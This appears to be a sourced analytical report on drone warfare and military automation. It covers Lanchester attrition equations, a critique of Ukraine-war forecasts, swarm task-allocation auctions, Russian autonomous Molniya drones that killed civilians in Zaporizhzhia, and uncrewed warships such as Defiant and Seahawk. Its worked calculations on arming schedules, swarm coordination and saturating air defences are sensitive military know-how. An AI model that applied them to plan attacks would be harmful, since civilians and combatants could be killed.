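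Regulation would slow the build-out, though Binder argues that construction would move to whichever state or country allowed it. This argument is stronger for weapons, because the government that writes the rules is also the customer. But if output doubles every year, a country that spends two years on permits will be producing a quarter as much as a rival without that delay.

Binder's figures also assume that nobody bombs the factories. An economy that doubles every year stops growing only if it loses half its capacity every year, and losing a tenth would lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to about 14. This calculation assumes that the damage is spread evenly. An unmanned factory has no workforce to kill or frighten away, but it needs constant electricity, and an enemy would look for the one substation or magnet plant that everything else depends on. Ukraine is trying something similar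 with long-range drone strikes on Russian industrial targets. Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin of RAND, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine’s Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026), argue that these strikes are adding to the strain on Russia's war economy.

### Arm now or build factories first

Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production. That is true of the capacity to make weapons, but a country fights with the weapons it has already made. Suppose two sides each start with enough capacity to make 100 drones a year. Each year, a side can either make drones or use all its capacity to double that capacity. One side makes drones from the first year, while the other doubles its capacity twice before making any. The table shows both strategies and a compromise between them.

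| Drones in stock after | Arms at once | Doubles once, then arms | Doubles twice, then arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Year 4 | 400 | 600 | 800 |

The side that doubles twice has 400 drones after three years, against its rival's 300, but it has none for the first two years and catches up only eight months into the third. Its rival has an obvious motive to strike before then. For a war at the end of year three, doubling once is better, since it also yields 400 drones and leaves the country unarmed for only one year. Doubling twice produces a larger arsenal than doubling once only from year four.

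More generally, if war comes in year N and a side switches from building capacity to making drones in year s, it will have

100 × 2^(s/T) × (N − s)

drones. This is largest when the switch comes about 1.44 doubling times before the war. If capacity doubles every year, a country expecting war in three years should build factories for about 19 months and then make drones, which gives it 425. If capacity doubles every two years, it should start arming after six weeks, and if doubling takes four years, it should arm immediately for any war less than about six years away. So reinvestment helps only a country that expects a fairly distant war, or whose factories double very fast.

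Binder's second instalment uses a similar idea from economics, the turnpike theorem. Under this theorem, the best plan over a long enough period is to grow as fast as possible and switch to making the wanted product only near the end. The switch is hard to time, though, because the enemy may choose when the period ends.

Binder finds that investing more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up the transition, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. A government could perhaps spend some of the rest on drones without slowing growth much, if the drones didn't need the same machine tools and electronics. Another reason to wait is that drones made in year one may be useless by year three, given how quickly Ukraine and Russia find countermeasures to each other's designs.

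### Why numbers count more than once

Whether 400 drones against 300 is a small lead or a decisive one depends on how they fight. The best-known answer comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British car and aircraft engineer who published equations for combat losses during the First World War. MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the standard derivation. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and let a and b be the number of enemy units that each red and each green unit destroys per day:

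dR/dt = −bG

dG/dt = −aR

Each side loses units in proportion to the size of the other. During the battle aR² − bG² stays constant, since the losses on the two sides of the subtraction cancel. A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of its numbers, and this relation is Lanchester's square law. If the two sides' drones are equally good, the survivor formula in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) reduces to the square root of the difference between the squares. For 1,400 drones against 1,000:

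√(1,400² − 1,000²) = √960,000 ≈ 980

The larger force destroys all 1,000 enemy drones and loses only 420, because it has more attackers and each drone it destroys reduces the fire against it for the rest of the battle. By the same formula, a force of 400 drones fighting 300 would have about 265 left.

Quality matters less than numbers. In MacKay's example, a force with twice the numbers beats one whose units are three times as effective. But the larger force has this advantage only if it fights all at once. If the 1,400 drones arrive in two waves of 700, the 1,000 defenders beat the first wave with 714 left and the second with 141 left. An arsenal that sends out each batch as it leaves the factory can easily lose this advantage.

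The square law assumes that every unit can see and hit every enemy unit, that survivors immediately turn to new targets, and that nobody retreats or sends reinforcements. If the two sides fire blindly into an area, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and a force of 1,400 that destroys a force of 1,000 has 400 units left. The result is the same if drones destroy each other one for one by collision, and most cheap attack drones are used up when they hit something. The square law suits drones that can shoot and survive, which few of the cheap drones in Ukraine can do.

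### Adding the factories

To bring in the arsenal, let each factory deliver p new drones a day, and let drones on both sides be equally effective, so that a and b are both k:

dR/dt = −kG + p

dG/dt = −kR + p

If both sides have exactly p/k drones, deliveries match losses and the numbers stay the same. With ten deliveries a day and each drone destroying one enemy drone every 100 days on average (k = 0.01), the balance is at 1,000 drones each. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens when the numbers are slightly off:

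d(R − G)/dt = k(R − G)

The gap grows by 1 percent a day and doubles every 69 days. If red starts with 1,010 drones and green with 990, and both factories produce the same number throughout, green has none left after about 460 days. The balance is also unstable when the sides start level, because a side that makes 2 percent more drones wins in about the same time. Green could hold the gap steady with 2 percent more production on the first day, but would need 20 percent more after 230 days.

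Other assumptions about replacement can make the balance stable. Wozencraft and Moose (1987), in *Characteristic Trajectories of Generalized Lanchester Equations*, add breakdowns and area fire to constant replacement and find four patterns, including some where one side's lead grows until it wins and others where the two forces settle into a draw. *War Duration*, a chapter of university lecture notes, describes a model by Ian Bellany in which each side has a maximum force and sends replacements faster the further it falls below it. Two equal sides reach a lasting stalemate if the fraction of the shortfall they refill each day is larger than k, which is 1 percent in the example above.

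A factory already working at full capacity is closer to the unstable case, because it can't raise output after heavy losses. A country with full warehouses and few ships to launch from would be closer to Bellany's case. His model also explains why wars of attrition spread to the factories. When the front is stable, a side can divert some effort to attacking the enemy's supplies at little risk, and if it damages them enough, the stalemate ends. With constant replacement, even a raid that permanently cut the enemy's output by 2 percent could eventually decide the war.

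### What the equations leave out

None of these equations includes defences. Jammers, nets and guns destroy drones, so a defender can win without launching any drones of its own. The equations also leave out terrain and concealment. MacKay notes that tanks hidden at the edge of a wood can aim their fire while the enemy has to shoot blindly, so a different law effectively applies to each side's fire. Range matters most for the force in this scenario. A thousand drones in a depot across an ocean cannot fight until something carries them within range, and if ships can launch only 100 at a time, only those 100 fight. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay extend the square law to cover such limits on deployment.

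The equations fit past battles poorly. Researchers have tried them on Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk, and the best-fitting version varies so much from battle to battle that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting a particular battle. One analysis of many battles found that a side's losses depended at least as much on its own numbers as on the enemy's, perhaps because a bigger force offers more targets.

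The war in Ukraine has provided a more public test. In February 2026, *Estimating Trajectories in Attritional Warfare* (Powell, 2026) used Lanchester's equations with replacement to forecast that Ukraine would reach a tipping point between May and August, and that its defence would collapse three to four months later. A May update, presented by multipolaritypod in *Formula developed by long-dead British polymath shows one side nearing defeat*, moved the tipping point to between July and September.

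Russian advances, however, had largely stalled by the middle of the year, and Ukraine's defence minister said that 35,203 Russian soldiers had been killed or seriously wounded in April, more than Russia could recruit, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). That count comes from one of the combatants, but a Ukrainian monitoring group estimated that Russia gained only 141 square kilometres that month.

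Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor who writes that the West has already suffered a strategic defeat in Ukraine, acknowledges the uncertainty in the data, but his inputs have other problems. He assumes Russia has a net gain of 700 to 900 units a day, yet by his own figures it recruits 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers a month and loses 27,000 to 36,000. He counts an armoured vehicle as ten soldiers and adds everything together, which MacKay had explained can't be right because numbers and effectiveness count differently under the square law. The sudden collapse comes from a multiplier of 2.5 that Powell applies once Ukraine falls below 73 percent of its peak strength, not from Lanchester's equations. The count also leaves out drones, although Ukraine was making millions of them. Powell mentions a "drone surge" only as a surprise that might upset the forecast.

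Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, was more careful. His *Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model* (2023), a plan published in advance, set out two hypotheses: economic power would decide the war in Ukraine's favour, or casualty rates would decide it in Russia's. In 2026 his model still favoured Russia, although the Russian army was barely advancing, according to IntelliNews' *Who is going to run out of men sooner*. Turchin compares Ukraine to a steam engine with a broken valve and says nobody can forecast when it will fail. He may yet be right about the winner, but without a date his model is not much help to a government deciding whether to build drones or factories.

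Both sides also keep changing the numbers that the equations hold constant. Russian casualties fell from 430,000 in 2024 to 418,000 in 2025 even though Russia took about a third more territory. Euromaidan Press attributes this partly to a switch from massed assaults to infiltration by small groups. In effect, Russian soldiers lowered k by becoming harder to find. Ukraine has changed p through its ePoints system, which RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) describes. Units that submit video of their kills earn points to buy more drones, so the most successful units get replacements fastest. An AI system in charge of its own factories could make both kinds of change much more often.

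## Drone swarms without pilots

The attrition equations count a drone as ready to fight once it arrives, but an ordinary FPV drone also needs a pilot. If one pilot can fly ten drones in a day, fewer than 3,000 pilots could fly Ukraine's ten million drones a year, which is not many for a large army. But a pilot flies only one drone at a time, so an attack by 1,000 drones at once needs 1,000 pilots and 1,000 video links, which the enemy can jam. Swarms could remove the need for both the pilots and the links if software can do the pilot's job.

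### What a pilot does

That job has six parts, and machines have taken over some much more than others. The table shows how far this had gone for each part in Ukraine and Russia by December 2026.

| Function | In service | Only in trials or limited combat use |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Autopilots that match the camera's view to stored images of the ground | Small drones that fly whole missions from take-off to landing |
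| Search | Software that finds vehicles in drone video for people to check | Drones that search an area alone |
| Recognition | Software that marks likely targets | Recognition that nobody checks |
| Decision to attack | People decide | Drones that choose their own final target |
| Final approach | Automatic lock-on after a person picks the target | Reliable pursuit of fast or camouflaged targets |
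| Coordination | Shared maps and radio relays, with people dividing the work | Small groups that coordinate automatically |

There seems to be no public evidence of hundreds of armed drones dividing up their own tasks in combat.

The final approach was the easiest part to automate. The pilot marks a target on the screen, the software stores its image, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the radio link fails. This helps only if the link lasts until the drone is close enough for the pilot to see the target. A Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch.

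Autonomous navigation handles that earlier stretch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and American and Ukrainian manufacturers for a March 2025 study. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent gets as many drones to their targets as building five times as many would. But Ukrainian forces expect these drones only to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so some that count as successes would do little damage to a tank.

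The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes another manufacturer who still called machine vision "raw" after testing it for almost two years. It worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. The difference may be partly due to better cameras and partly because some of CSIS's interviewees had products to sell.

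So far autonomy has reduced the skill needed to operate drones more than the labour. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with these functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, but a person still launches it and usually picks the target.

### How drones can share out tasks

Coordination is a different kind of problem, and the textbook solution is an auction. Suppose drones A, B and C must search three areas, and the flight times in minutes are:

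| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 8 |

In the simplest auction, each drone bids for its nearest area, and the drone with the shortest flight wins. Drones A and B both bid for North, and A wins by a minute. B then bids for Centre, but drone C is closer, so B has to fly 12 minutes to South. The three flights add up to 23 minutes.

A better rule is for each drone to bid the time it would lose by going to its second choice. B would lose four minutes if it couldn't have North and A would lose only two, so B gets North. A then bids for Centre, since going to South instead would take it five minutes longer. C would lose only one minute by switching to South, so A gets Centre and C goes to South. The flights now take 19 minutes in total, the least possible for these three drones, and the longest takes eight minutes instead of 12.

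The drones can run the auction without a central computer. Each drone keeps a list of the highest bid it has received for each area and passes the list to its neighbours. If it receives a higher bid for its own area, it gives the area up and bids for another. A fixed rule, such as preferring the lower serial number, settles ties.

Now suppose each search takes five minutes and the enemy shoots B down on its way to North. When B's regular messages have stopped for a set time, A and C delete its claim to North and bid again, this time with the earliest minute they could get there after searching their own areas. If the flight to North takes three minutes from Centre and seven from South, A can arrive at minute 14 and C at minute 20. A wins and finishes searching North at minute 19. The group still covers every area, but takes six minutes longer than the 13 it would have needed with all three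 drones.

However, the other drones can't tell a jammed drone from a dead one. If B is only out of contact, A will needlessly search North a second time, and in an attack two drones might hit the same lorry. Waiting longer before deleting a claim would prevent some of this duplication, but the swarm would then be slower to replace drones that really are lost.

Late or lost messages also disrupt the auction. If C doesn't receive the message that A has outbid it for Centre, both fly there and no drone goes to South. If the message arrives two minutes late, C turns round. If it never arrives, South has to wait until one of them finishes and finds South unclaimed.

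When every drone sends its list directly to every other, radio traffic grows much faster than the swarm. Ten drones need 90 deliveries per round, and 1,000 drones need 999,000. Large swarms would therefore exchange data mostly between nearby drones, so information would take longer to cross the swarm, and one system commanding many swarms would face further delays. The auction also only divides tasks, so it would run just as well with a wrong list of targets.

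### What both armies were using in 2025

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. In March, CSIS had concluded that autonomy, in the sense of pursuing a goal independently in unpredictable conditions, was not yet present on the battlefield. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Swarming was limited to small experiments.

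Some autonomous weapons were nevertheless already flying. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone that flew in test groups of two to six, with differently coloured wings so that the drones could recognise one another. It reportedly found, classified and chose targets without an operator's approval for the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that Vladimir Putin had put Russian drone production at 1.5 million over the previous year. At that launch rate, these drones made up roughly 1 percent of the total.

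The same article describes small Ukrainian swarms in which the drones coordinate automatically under one pilot. People decide on the use of force beforehand. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones smuggled into Russia, and AI took over the flight when a drone lost contact with its pilot. This use of AI as a backup is not evidence that the 117 drones acted as a swarm.

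### The drones over Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv

The best-documented case from 2026 is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. A Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent it to the station and left it to choose the exact target. Its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a nearby building. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

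Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation behind these reports, lists the evidence that the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they contained Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts could read the code, which specified the kinds of object to attack.

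That is fairly strong evidence about the type of drone, but weaker evidence about this particular one. The reporters saw the wreckage of two others, and it's impossible to tell what a drone had selected if it crashed short of its target. The radio silence also suggests that the six were not a swarm of the kind described above, which assigns tasks by auction. They may have been able to see one another, but they had no radio link for bidding on tasks.

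Accounts differ on how widely Russia was using autonomous Molniya drones. Kostenko (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reports that three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advises Zelensky, was already warning of their mass use at Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's summary calls the system experimental and says Russia began testing it there in May. Until then, according to Meduza, only automatic lock-on after a human had chosen the target had been in use at scale.

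*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how, by autumn, Russia had also put cameras on long-range drones and linked them through *mesh networks*, in which each drone relays signals for the others. Such a network provides the communications a swarm needs, but it can also carry video to a distant operator, and drones that relay messages do not necessarily divide up tasks among themselves.

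Kyiv's defenders jam such links, which may protect the intended target but endanger nearby buildings. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) cites Beskrestnov's explanation that the drones then have to select targets with their onboard systems. Under one program, a jammed drone keeps searching until it runs out of fuel, and under another it strikes wherever it is. Beskrestnov gave those details to the Financial Times, and Skuratov (2026) summarises its report in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*.

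Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. She also cites analyst Ivan Luzghin's estimate that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate its guidance and civilians' videos to check the results. He is inferring Russia's motives, but daylight raids make little sense if the only aim is to get drones past the defences.

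Such testing would fit the pattern Bondar found in April. Russia takes available AI tools, tries them in combat and scales up what works, as Small Wars Journal's *CSIS Report* (2026) summarises it. In September one of Zelensky's advisers said Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks for drones, according to BFM.ru's *В Киеве заявили о технологическом преимуществе России в ИИ-дронах* (2026).

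Ukraine is also testing autonomous weapons. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has described trials in Crimea of systems that select their own targets. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones as early as 2024. Small Wars Journal (2026) treats a report of such killings as disputed and notes that Ukraine's official position prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That rule probably refers to the decision to attack, since taken literally it would ban the automatic lock-on that Ukraine buys in quantity.

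The 2025 finding therefore needs an update. Russia has now repeatedly used drones in combat that select their own final target, although people still choose the city or the petrol station. No one has yet demonstrated a large swarm. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, but this is a forecast, and Zelensky has an interest in making it because he is asking for more help.

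### Ground robots that took positions and prisoners

Ukraine has made more progress in removing soldiers from assaults than in removing the operators who control the machines. In December 2024, its forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, the drones attacked from above, and the surviving robots drove back. People steered all the machines remotely, although CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation.

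In June 2025 Russian soldiers surrendered to a wheeled robot carrying 138 pounds (63 kg) of explosives. Drones overhead filmed them holding up cardboard signs. In 2026 Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that its defenders had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, or about 240 a day. Most were probably supply runs and evacuations rather than assaults.

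No firm count of the operators seems to be public for any of these actions. At Lyptsi, dozens of manually controlled machines imply dozens of operators, or somewhat fewer if pilots flew several drones in turn, plus the people who prepared the machines and watched the video. The robots may not have reduced the number of soldiers involved, but they moved those soldiers out of range, which matters a great deal to an army as short of infantry as the one described in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026).

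### What can stop a swarm

Jamming pushed both armies towards autonomy, but also towards a cheaper alternative, the fibre-optic FPV drone. They turned to it in 2024 and early 2025, while machine vision was disappointing its developers. The cable lets a human keep control despite jamming, but it doesn't help one person fly a hundred drones, as a swarm requires.

Recognition errors in conditions unlike the training data are harder to fix. In early 2024 a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. CSIS reports that AI can identify decoys and camouflaged targets that fool people, but needs constant new data as the enemy changes its methods of deception. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly. This probably makes each model worse at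 recognising anything unusual.

When real targets are rare, most of the objects that software flags as targets can be something else. Suppose software flags 95 percent of real targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. In an area with ten targets and 990 other objects, it flags nine or ten of the targets and about 50 of the others. If drones attacked everything flagged, about five attacks in six would hit the wrong thing. A pilot who looks at each object first prevents many of these mistakes, but a swarm without pilots doesn't have that check.

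An enemy can also learn from lost drones what its decoys should imitate. The computer from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see its terrain images and target categories. Ukraine encrypts its own software to prevent this.

Batteries limit small swarms in particular. For example, a drone might have a 180 watt-hour battery and motors that draw 600 watts, which would let it fly for 18 minutes. A 15-watt computer would shorten that by less than half a minute, but circling for five minutes while the rest of the group arrives would use more than a quarter of the charge. In the search example, drone A would have run out about a minute before it finished North, so bids in the auction need to include remaining battery life. Cold also reduces battery capacity, fog and rain blind cameras, and snow can make the ground look unlike the stored images.

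Some weapons are built specifically to stop drones. An interceptor drone rams its target or explodes beside it. Interceptors can be far cheaper than the long-range drones they destroy, but a fast drone can outrun them. A jet drone at 500 km/h covers ten kilometres in 72 seconds, while a 300 km/h interceptor covers six, so the defender has to launch from close to the drone's path. A microwave weapon disrupts or burns out electronics and can affect every drone in its beam at once, which makes it more threatening to a dense swarm than to a single drone. But the beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power, and shielding helps protect the drones. Lasers have to stay on one target at a time. Kryzhanivska reported in November that Ukraine's Blysk laser had shot down its first jet-powered Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed.

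### Whether swarms favour attack or defence

Attackers benefit when their drones arrive together. If a port's defences can destroy 50 drones during one raid, 60 drones arriving together get ten through, while six separate groups of ten may get none through. Attackers don't need a swarm for this, because they can use a timetable. A swarm can also reassign targets after losses, but the defender can use the same auction to assign interceptors. The defender's drones also fly shorter distances, can land to recharge, and can receive instructions through cables that nobody can jam from the air.

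Cheap drones seem to have favoured the defender at the front so far. Commanders attribute up to 70 or 80 percent of casualties to drones, and soldiers crossing open ground are easier to find than soldiers in a cellar. Russia's slow advances are consistent with this, although mines, artillery and troop shortages also contributed.

The attacker has done better against cities. In September 2026, Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) cited reports of a Russian "leap forward" in mass-producing long-range drones and cruise missiles that are harder to intercept. Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare can neither bring down nor redirect the new drones, and that the missiles that work against them are all imported (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Ukraine was nevertheless shooting down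 80 percent of the jet-powered drones by early December, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, who told reporters that the remaining 20 percent were "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

At that rate an attacker has to launch 500 drones for 100 to get through. If the defence improves to 90 percent, the attacker has to launch 1,000, so a modest gain for the defender can cancel a doubling of the attacker's factories. If the defence slips to 60 percent, 250 are enough.

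Nearly all of this evidence comes from drones with pilots, preset routes or a little autonomy at the end of the flight, and no two large swarms have fought each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, seem right to leave open whether emerging military technologies will favour attack or defence. Any advantage may also be brief, since UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that battlefield technology changes that quickly.

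## Warships and carriers without crews

The ships that could carry large numbers of drones across an ocean have crews. An American aircraft carrier sails with about 5,000 people, many of whom look after the others by cooking, washing clothes or running the sickbay. A carrier without a crew would not need that work, but designers would still have to remove seven other jobs, automate them or move them ashore.

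| Job | What could replace the sailors | How far this had come by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watchkeeping | Software steers, and somebody ashore or on another ship can take over | Works on ocean passages |
| Engine repair | Spare machinery takes over from whatever fails, and a shipyard repairs it later | A year without repairs is unproven |
| Damage control | Sealed compartments, gas, sprinklers and remotely operated valves | Can deal with small fires and leaks |
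| Flight deck | Automatic landing, and robots to move and tie down aircraft | Landing works; people do the handling |
| Arming | The ship leaves port with its weapons in sealed launchers | Works for one load |
| Refuelling | A tanker passes over a hose that connects by itself | Works, with people on the tanker |
| Guarding the ship | Cameras, locked hatches, escorts and a supervisor far away | Largely untested |

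Automation of watchkeeping is the most advanced. In 2026 the unmanned Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles by itself from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, according to a Leidos statement in Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). Leidos counts 14,000 hours of autonomous operation across all its vessels, or about 19 months of continuous sailing for one ship. This is good evidence that software can steer a ship across an ocean, where there is little to hit, but weaker evidence that the machinery can run unattended, because people could work on the vessels between voyages and sometimes during them. When the US Navy sent a group of unmanned ships across the Pacific in 2023, some had sailors aboard to make sure that everything ran properly, according to Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* (2025).

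### Defiant, a ship with no room for people

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built *Defiant* to avoid that compromise. Nobody is supposed to be on board at sea, even during refuelling. The ship is 55 metres long, weighs 240 tonnes, can carry 60 tonnes of cargo and has a top speed of 20 knots, according to Naval Technology's *NOMARS Programme, US*. It has no toilets, galley or passageways, so few openings weaken its internal walls, and the hull is only as wide as its largest machinery requires. The builder, Serco, told TWZ that 14 men welded the hull in 14 months (*Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At Sea Demonstration*, 2025).

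DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) describes a ship designed for "graceful degradation", because nobody is aboard to make repairs. Individual machines may fail, but the ship has enough of them that it should still reach 15 knots after a year at sea. It then goes to a yard that normally services yachts, where workers replace whole modules.

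Carrying spare generators could help a ship run without a crew. Suppose a ship needs two working generators, and each has a one-in-five chance of failing during the year. If it carries two, the chance that both last the year is 64 percent. If it carries four, the chance that at least two last is 97 percent. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated, but dirty fuel, a seawater leak or a software fault could stop all four generators on the same day.

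Serco's target is 90 percent availability, which allows 36 days out of action a year. Fuel is a bigger constraint. *Defiant* has a range of 7,000 nautical miles, and if it could cover that distance at 15 knots, it would run out of fuel after 19 days. A year at sea would therefore require refuelling about 18 times or long periods of drifting.

The trials have been much shorter than a year. According to DARPA's running log, *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, *Defiant* left Washington state on 4 September 2025 and reached Port Hueneme in California after five days and 1,100 nautical miles, averaging about nine knots. In the following week it docked by itself, came close to 20 knots and received water through a refuelling hose with nobody aboard. It travelled another 1,000 nautical miles before arriving in Long Beach at the end of September, and spent the winter there.

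DARPA says the winter's "engineering changes" were needed to make the ship more reliable and robust, but it doesn't name any failures. By March 2026 the ship was on acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery-control software. In May DARPA chose it to test a new low-maintenance generator, which is meant to make unmanned ships easier to keep running, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform*.

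In November 2026, a company called Arc won a contract to supply *Defiant* with a new electrical system that will monitor itself and fix some faults. It will also allow remote start-up of the high-voltage equipment, which "once required a technician", according to MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026). If that was true of *Defiant*, the ship needed a technician to switch it on even though it has no room for people. MarineLink also puts its endurance without people at up to 90 days, a quarter of the original goal. DARPA had planned a three-month demonstration in 2022, and there seems to be no public report that the ship has completed one.

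Engines tested on their own have done better. The US Navy tests diesel engines for its unmanned ships by running them for 720 hours (30 days) with no maintenance or human intervention. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, lists six teams that have passed.

Crewed ships can also break down. In July 2026 the destroyer USS Benfold drifted without power for four days with about 300 sailors aboard, according to the Washington Examiner's *US Navy destroyer drifted four days without power in South China Sea*. But sailors can look for the fault and rig a temporary repair. An unmanned ship without power would need a tow or a boarding party, and in wartime the enemy might reach it first.

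### Seahawk and USS Theodore Roosevelt

The US Navy has gone further with *Seahawk*, a smaller ship than *Defiant* and the successor to *Sea Hunter*. It displaces 145 long tons fully loaded, nearly a third of which is fuel. The Navy moved it from experiments to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, as Eshleman (2026) records in *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*. In October Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group (the aircraft carrier and its escorts) had become the first to deploy with a large unmanned surface vessel.

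Vincent (2026) reported the announcement in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, but the Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it was. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) identifies it as *Seahawk*, which Leidos had already said in September was working with the group. Cao gave 8 October as the departure date, but other accounts say the carrier left San Diego in late September. The carrier was in Japan by 16 October, which fits the earlier date better.

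Little is publicly known about what *Seahawk* has done since. Before the deployment, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Breaking Defense that it would probably scout for the group and perhaps carry out electronic warfare (*A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*). It can stay out longer than a helicopter and watch from far away. Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) notes that *Seahawk* was unarmed when Leidos delivered it and that the Navy hasn't released its current configuration. It is a long-range scout, and nothing suggests that it launches attack drones.

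*Seahawk* has trouble keeping up because it is slower than the carrier and may need fuel more often than the other ships. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's unmanned vessel development group, said in Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* that it "can't be an anchor" for the ships around it. A crewed tanker, USNS Guadalupe, practised refuelling it off California, and the destroyer USS Chafee practised later. Clark worries that more refuelling would mean more visits by tankers, which are easy targets.

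The best public evidence on who supervises *Seahawk* is a photo caption from *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026). It describes a chief petty officer from Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 13 operating a maritime surveillance system on board the carrier in April. So sailors on the carrier handled at least some of the sensors during training. The Navy was setting up three unmanned surface vessel divisions in January, according to Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026). *Seahawk* steers itself around other ships and closed areas, and people can take control of it through more than one communications link.

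The Navy doesn't seem to have published how many people do this work on the deployment, or whether some of them are ashore. Their number and location matter for the plan to make half the surface fleet unmanned by 2045, which DefenseScoop describes in *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. They would also matter if an enemy sank the controlling ship, a problem Shephard raises in *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

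### Existing drone carriers

No navy is known to have an armed carrier with neither a crew nor pilots. The ships that come closest either sail without a crew or carry aircraft without pilots.

| Ship | Is the ship unmanned? | Are its aircraft unmanned? |
|---|---|---|
| *Zhu Hai Yun* (China) | Partly. It can steer itself or accept remote control in open water, but has a crew | Yes. It carries research drones for the air, the surface and underwater, and is unarmed |
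| *Sichuan*, the first Type 076 (China) | No | Partly. It has a catapult for large drones and also carries helicopters |
| *Anadolu* (Turkey) | No | Partly. It flies armed TB3 drones, with operators, alongside helicopters |
| *Shahid Bagheri* (Iran) | No | Mostly. It was a converted container ship with a runway for drones, and also carried helicopters |
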